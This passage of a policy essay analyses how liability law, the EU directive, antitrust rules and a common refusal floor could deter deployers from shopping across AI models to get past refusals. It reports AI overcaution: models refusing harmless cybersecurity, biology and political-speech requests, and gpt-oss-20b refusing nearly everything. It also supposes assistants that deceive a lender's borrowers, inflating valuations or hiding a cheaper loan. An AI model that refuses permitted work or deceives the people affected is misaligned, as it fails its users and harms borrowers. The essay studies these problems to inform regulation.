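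Where the directive does apply, both the deployer and the provider can be liable. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company trained the model. The model's provider may be liable if the model is a defective component, but not if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. A deployer that removes the refusals from an open-weight model and puts it into use could also count as a manufacturer, if the change created a new hazard or raised the risk. The victim can seek full compensation from any liable company, and a contract can't remove that right.

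Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has, so a deployer that never logged its other attempts would have little to hand over. The existence of a better product also doesn't prove a defect, so a victim would need to show more than that four other models had refused.

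EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many were late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and five countries had made no visible start. Germany's parliament passed its version in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). On December 4, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so they may have to rely on older law in countries that missed the deadline.

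The AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems further duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning trained people to oversee the system. A company takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A lender that used an ordinary chatbot to judge whether applicants were creditworthy could therefore legally become the provider. Like the Act's logging duty, these rules start in December 2027. Regulators enforce them with fines, which do not compensate victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI harms caused by someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

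California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It creates no new right to sue. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it, and they can blame each other, according to the legal database AGORA. For example, a provider could blame the lender's misleading instructions while the lender blames the model.

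In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only about C$800, but the case supports holding deployers responsible for what their assistants tell customers.

In another case that year, Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant's discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplies employers with software that screens applications. She accepted that a supplier could be liable as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

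Two US Senate bills from 2025 would divide liability differently. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems, and would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers rely on their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when its term ends in January 2027.

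### Four ways to divide the liability

None of these laws deals directly with a deployer that keeps trying models until one gives the answer it wants. The table compares four designs that could.

| Design | Risk of excess refusals | If the deployer can't pay | If contracts shift the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer is liable if it overrides a refusal without good reason | Low for providers, but deployers may avoid strict models | Victim may get nothing | Deployer may seek protection from the provider whose model complied |
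| Provider is liable for exceptions it grants without checks | Moderate, since small customers may lose access | Victim can claim from the provider | Provider will ask customers to cover its losses |
| Both are liable, with lower penalties for complete records | Moderate | Victim can claim from the provider | Victim is safe, but incentives may weaken |
| Deployer must carry insurance | Depends on what insurers demand | Insurer pays, up to a limit | Premiums must reflect the deployer's behaviour |

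Under the first design, a deployer that overrides a refusal by sending the request to another model must record a good reason, and is liable for any harm if it has none. The lender's fraud team could easily justify asking what forged payslips look like, but the marketing team would struggle to justify guessing applicants' religion.

But a deployer could avoid the duty by starting with the most permissive model, so that no refusal occurred. In the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, a laboratory that began with Llama 3.3 70B would hardly ever have had to give a reason, while one that began with Kimi K2.6 would have had to for nearly every request. Basing the duty on the kind of request would be better. Guessing an applicant's religion would then require a good reason whichever model did it, and an earlier refusal would be evidence that the deployer had been warned. This design would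 not address inflated valuations, which involve no refusal.

**Exceptions without checks.** Under the second design, a provider that relaxes its filters for a particular customer would be liable for any resulting harm unless it had checked who the customer was and why it needed the exception. Anthropic and OpenAI already make such checks, so the rule would mainly discourage them from approving a weak application from a large customer. It is also less likely than general liability to cause excess refusals, because a provider that checks properly would not be liable.

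A provider could avoid liability by loosening the filter for everyone, since nobody would then have an exception. The rule's drafters would also have to decide whether moderating the developer interface more lightly than the public website counts as an exception. If it doesn't, the rule may not cover the largest difference in treatment.

**Shared liability and records.** In the third design, the victim can claim the full loss from either company, as the Australian councils could. Courts then divide the cost according to what each company did. The deployer also pays a penalty for shopping, which is lower if it kept complete records. Keeping records should not excuse the deployer from compensating the victim; otherwise, a lender could shop openly and protect itself by logging every attempt.

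The penalty for missing records has to be high enough that a shopper will not destroy them. In the earlier example, a lender with complete records faces an expected penalty of $40,000 (40% of $100,000). Without records, the chance of detection falls to 5% and the expected penalty to $5,000. If inspectors ask for the records of one decision in ten, a separate $350,000 penalty for having none makes up the difference. If they ask for one in five, $175,000 is enough, which even the small mortgage company could pay.

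Contracts between companies are the main weakness here. Sometimes they assign the cost correctly, as when a provider makes a lender pay for harm caused by the lender's own misleading instructions. But a provider could also win customers by promising to cover their liability, including penalties. That promise would be a form of catering, because it would remove a lender's reason not to shop for the outputs it wants. The law could prevent this by barring companies from passing on penalties, while still letting them pass on compensation.

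Compulsory insurance would protect victims when a deployer cannot pay. In the Australian case, the court ordered LGFS's insurer to cover what LGFS owed the councils, up to A$20 million including legal costs. If an AI model has no solvent provider, the deployer's policy may be a victim's only source of compensation.

An insurer would also have reason to inspect a lender's records and charge more if the lender kept choosing the highest valuation. If premiums stayed the same whatever the lender chose, insurance would make shopping cheaper, because the insurer would bear the loss. Insurers that know little about AI may require lenders to use the model that refuses most often, which would bring back excess caution. They could instead base premiums on how each lender's valuations compare with later sale prices.

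Liability policies commonly exclude intentional wrongdoing, so they might not cover a deployer that deliberately shopped for a model. A compulsory insurance scheme would have to make the insurer pay the victim anyway and then recover the money from the deployer. Many claims could also arrive together. If hundreds of lenders had chosen the same model for its generous valuations, a fall in house prices would expose all their inflated valuations, and an insurer that had priced each lender's risk separately might be unable to pay.

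## Should every provider have to refuse the same things?

Liability makes a permissive model risky to use, but the model stays on sale. A common floor, a minimum that binds every provider, would take it off the market. If every provider had to refuse to guess people's religion from their names, the lender couldn't get those guesses from any provider's model, however many it tried.

Refusals achieve much less unless every provider follows the same rule, because fallback software needs to find only one model that complies with the request. A provider that would like to refuse has good reason to want its rivals bound too, since it won't lose customers to them if they must also refuse.

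A minimum standard for all providers suits refusals and honesty norms, where a rule can specify what a model must not do. It does little to stop deployers from shopping for verdicts. Even if a regulator required every valuation model to be right on average, a lender could still inflate its valuations by running several models and keeping the highest result.

### Who would set it?

A law can require a minimum set of refusals even from providers that would never agree to one. The United States has hardly used this power. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The government had introduced a voluntary pre-release safety check that exempted open-source models.

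A large buyer can set a minimum standard through its contracts. *The Safety Divide*, by the ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, recommends that governments vet any open-weight model and host it securely before using it. A mortgage investor could similarly reject loans unless the lender used an approved valuation model. This works when the buyer wants the same things as those who rely on the model's outputs. The Pentagon, however, used its contracts to demand fewer restrictions. A provider that meets one buyer's standard can still sell a less restricted model to other buyers.

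A contract that set the floor as a high score on a test like ADL's own would favour models that are useless for legitimate work. ADL's researchers gave 17 open-weight models ten prompts, ten times each, and scored them partly on how often they refused. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 out of 1, partly because it refused nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o (0.75 against 0.94), perhaps because OpenAI designed it to give partial answers instead of refusing. ADL calls the study exploratory, and its keyword searches may have misclassified some answers.

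### Why providers can't simply agree

In the United States, competition law makes it risky for providers to write a common rule together, even though they know their models best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn some, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification.

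*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this law to a proposed joint pause in AI development. A provider that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact is much riskier because the features that would make it work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A shared list of refusals would restrict competition less than a pause, since providers could still release new models and compete on everything else. A court might also be more sympathetic if the list covered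 only help with crimes. But the list would still be an agreement among rivals not to sell something that customers want.

In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over a looser kind of coordination, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down after their leaders publicly supported a proposal by Dario Amodei. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Felstead thinks a statute would largely remove the legal problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

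AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to build a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance on what companies may do together. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that keep rivals out. By contrast, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

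### Would a common rule help the largest providers?

A legal minimum for refusals could also keep rivals out of the market, even if nobody intended it to. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how users choose among models that may refuse them, then simulated how different refusal policies would affect market shares.

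Researchers found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source ones, but refused more often. The weaker open-source models could therefore compete for risky requests. Making every model follow the same refusal policy could concentrate the market in favour of the proprietary models.

A hypothetical market with two models shows why. Of every 100 requests, 20 are risky. The stronger model refuses 12 of those, and the weaker one answers everything. When both would answer, users choose the stronger model three times out of four.

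| Policy | Requests the stronger model wins | Requests the weaker model wins | Stronger model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger model refuses | 66 | 34 | 66% |
| Both refuse the same 12 | 66 | 22 | 75% |
| Neither refuses | 75 | 25 | 75% |

The stronger model's share of requests rises whether the common policy is strict or lax, because the weaker model was getting some of its requests only through the difference in policies. In this example, under a strict policy, the weaker model loses 12 requests and the stronger model gains none.

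The London School of Economics' repository holds only the abstract of Kireyev and Vitorino's study. The abstract gives the direction of their result but no figures, so it is unclear how much concentration would rise or how strict the simulated policies were. The study also concerns uniform policies. A legal minimum that let providers set stricter rules of their own would probably have a smaller effect.

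Votes are an imperfect guide to market shares because voters pay nothing. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that voters' tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone and formatting. A company that needs a model for insurance claims also has to consider price, contracts and where its data will go.

People who dislike a refusal may not leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied conversation logs from 15 models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Because the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, Kireyev could estimate a refusal's effect by comparing what users did next. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect for the rest. Even where users stopped, the logs don't show whether they went to a competitor.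 If many of them stayed, the weaker models gain less from their rivals' refusals than votes would suggest.

Whether more concentration would matter depends partly on how many strong providers remain. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that a White House official counted at least five leading AI companies in March 2026 and saw no problem. Five may be enough to keep prices down, but a laboratory that all five refuse would have no other leading provider to turn to.

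### Models that anyone can alter

Open-weight models leave a gap in any minimum set of refusals, because a provider can't control what others do with a model after releasing it. Wright reports that a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a product at the end of August 2026 based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of the usual safeguards removed. The startup advertises that the product will do security work that other models refuse. Even this company says its models won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

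Wright thinks the product is aimed at developers who are tired of excessive refusals. Many customers had complained in June that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. If a floor blocked a lot of legitimate work, more customers would go to sellers like this one.

A US law could stop an American company from selling such a product, because the company has to advertise and collect payments. It would be much harder to stop a deployer from altering a model on its own computers or buying access abroad. The law would still hinder shopping and make the deployer's motive clearer. A lender that used an illegal model to guess applicants' religion could hardly claim it had merely switched to a less cautious supplier.

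### Which outputs would stay scarce?

A minimum set of refusals shared by all providers would do the most good where only the leading models can fulfill the request. Guessing religion from names does not require a leading model, and neither does writing a misleading sales pitch, which the small open-weight models in El and Zou's experiment could already do. For requests like these, a rule that bound only the largest providers would leave deployers with many alternatives.

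Difficult cyberattacks and advanced biology are different because a model that complies may not be capable enough to help. In a crude example, ADL asked models for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. Google's Gemma-3 readily complied, but nearly all of its addresses were wrong. A model that makes mistakes at every step would be even less useful to a criminal with a complicated plan.

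This protection weakens as open-weight models improve. It is also incomplete from the start, because Kireyev and Vitorino's results suggest that some users will accept a weaker answer rather than none. A floor on dangerous capabilities can give defenders time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak, but legislators shouldn't expect it to keep those capabilities scarce permanently.

### What would legitimate users lose?

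Providers don't share a standard that a legislator could copy into law. In biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, the choice of model explained about three times as much of the variation in refusals as the request itself did. A laboratory whose request is unreasonably refused can now try another model, but that would no longer help if every provider had to match the strictest one.

Political speech gives a stronger reason for caution. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six providers for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% about places with restrictive ones. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, so the restrictive laws did not apply. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to write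 a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law against insulting the monarch.

The Oversight Board used only a few prompts and could not determine the cause. Providers may have chosen these refusals, or they may come from the models' training data. Either way, companies that build on the models can pass the refusals on to customers who don't know which model they are using.

Because models differ, people can get around a refusal by switching to another model. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested older models and found that they refused most often when a request concerned China or Russia. But Mixtral 8x7B complied at a high rate regardless of country, so an exile who wanted to write a protest leaflet could have switched to it. A government with the power to require certain refusals from every provider could close off that option at all lawful ones, imposing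 refusals on people who never asked for them.

### When competition works for the user

Variety can also protect users from providers' own interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model aims to help patients recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. One company's gain is another's loss, so the biases cancel out and the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's, even though no single model's aims do.

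More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes within a distance ε of the user's. Providers release their models, and the user tests them all and keeps the one that serves her best. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing its model alone. In any such equilibrium, the user's benefit is at least

U* − 2ε,

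where U* is what she would get from a model that shared her aims perfectly.

To see why, suppose she got less. Any provider could then attract her by offering the perfect model. If none does, each must value the present outcome at least as much as the one the perfect model would produce. The same holds for any weighted average of their aims. One such average nearly matches the user's aims, so she can't be much worse off than she would be with the perfect model. The match may be off by ε for each of the two outcomes, which gives the 2ε.

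Collina and colleagues also tested the assumption. They wrote 100 variations of a model's instructions and looked for the weighted combination closest to a target set of judgements. The combination's error was about 52% lower than the best single version's on ethical questions, and about 75% lower on film ratings. The experiments are simple, and the theory assumes that users can judge the models well, but the results support the idea that users benefit from having a choice of models with different flaws.

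The result protects the person who chooses the model, not the others who rely on its output. When a lender chooses, the aim is to close profitable loans. If the providers' aims combine to match that aim, competition will give the lender nearly everything it could get from a perfectly obedient model, including inflated valuations or an assistant that hides the cheaper loan. Borrowers may therefore be worse off when competition works better for the lender.

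By the same mathematics, a common floor could keep the lender from counting on competition to supply a dishonest assistant. If every provider preferred that its model tell borrowers the truth, every weighted combination of providers would prefer that too. But if even one provider wanted exactly what the lender wants, the lender could count on competition again.

### How high should the floor be?

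These arguments support a law that requires every provider to refuse a small set of requests and leaves providers free to be stricter. Openly harmful biology requests are a good candidate for that set. Several leading models already refuse all of them, so a rule limited to such requests would mainly affect the most permissive models and would hinder legitimate laboratories very little.

Every provider should also have to refuse to seriously deceive a deployer's own customers. Petrova and Burden's tests showed that some providers can already build models that resist instructions to mislead, and the rule would hurt hardly any honest businesses.

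Requests about dangerous proteins with a plausible medical purpose are a poor fit for a shared minimum of required refusals, because the right answer depends on who is asking. Providers can handle those requests better by checking customers' identities and purposes. The minimum should not require providers to refuse political criticism. Any test of compliance should also count refusals of harmless requests, or a provider could pass by refusing those too, as gpt-oss-20b did.
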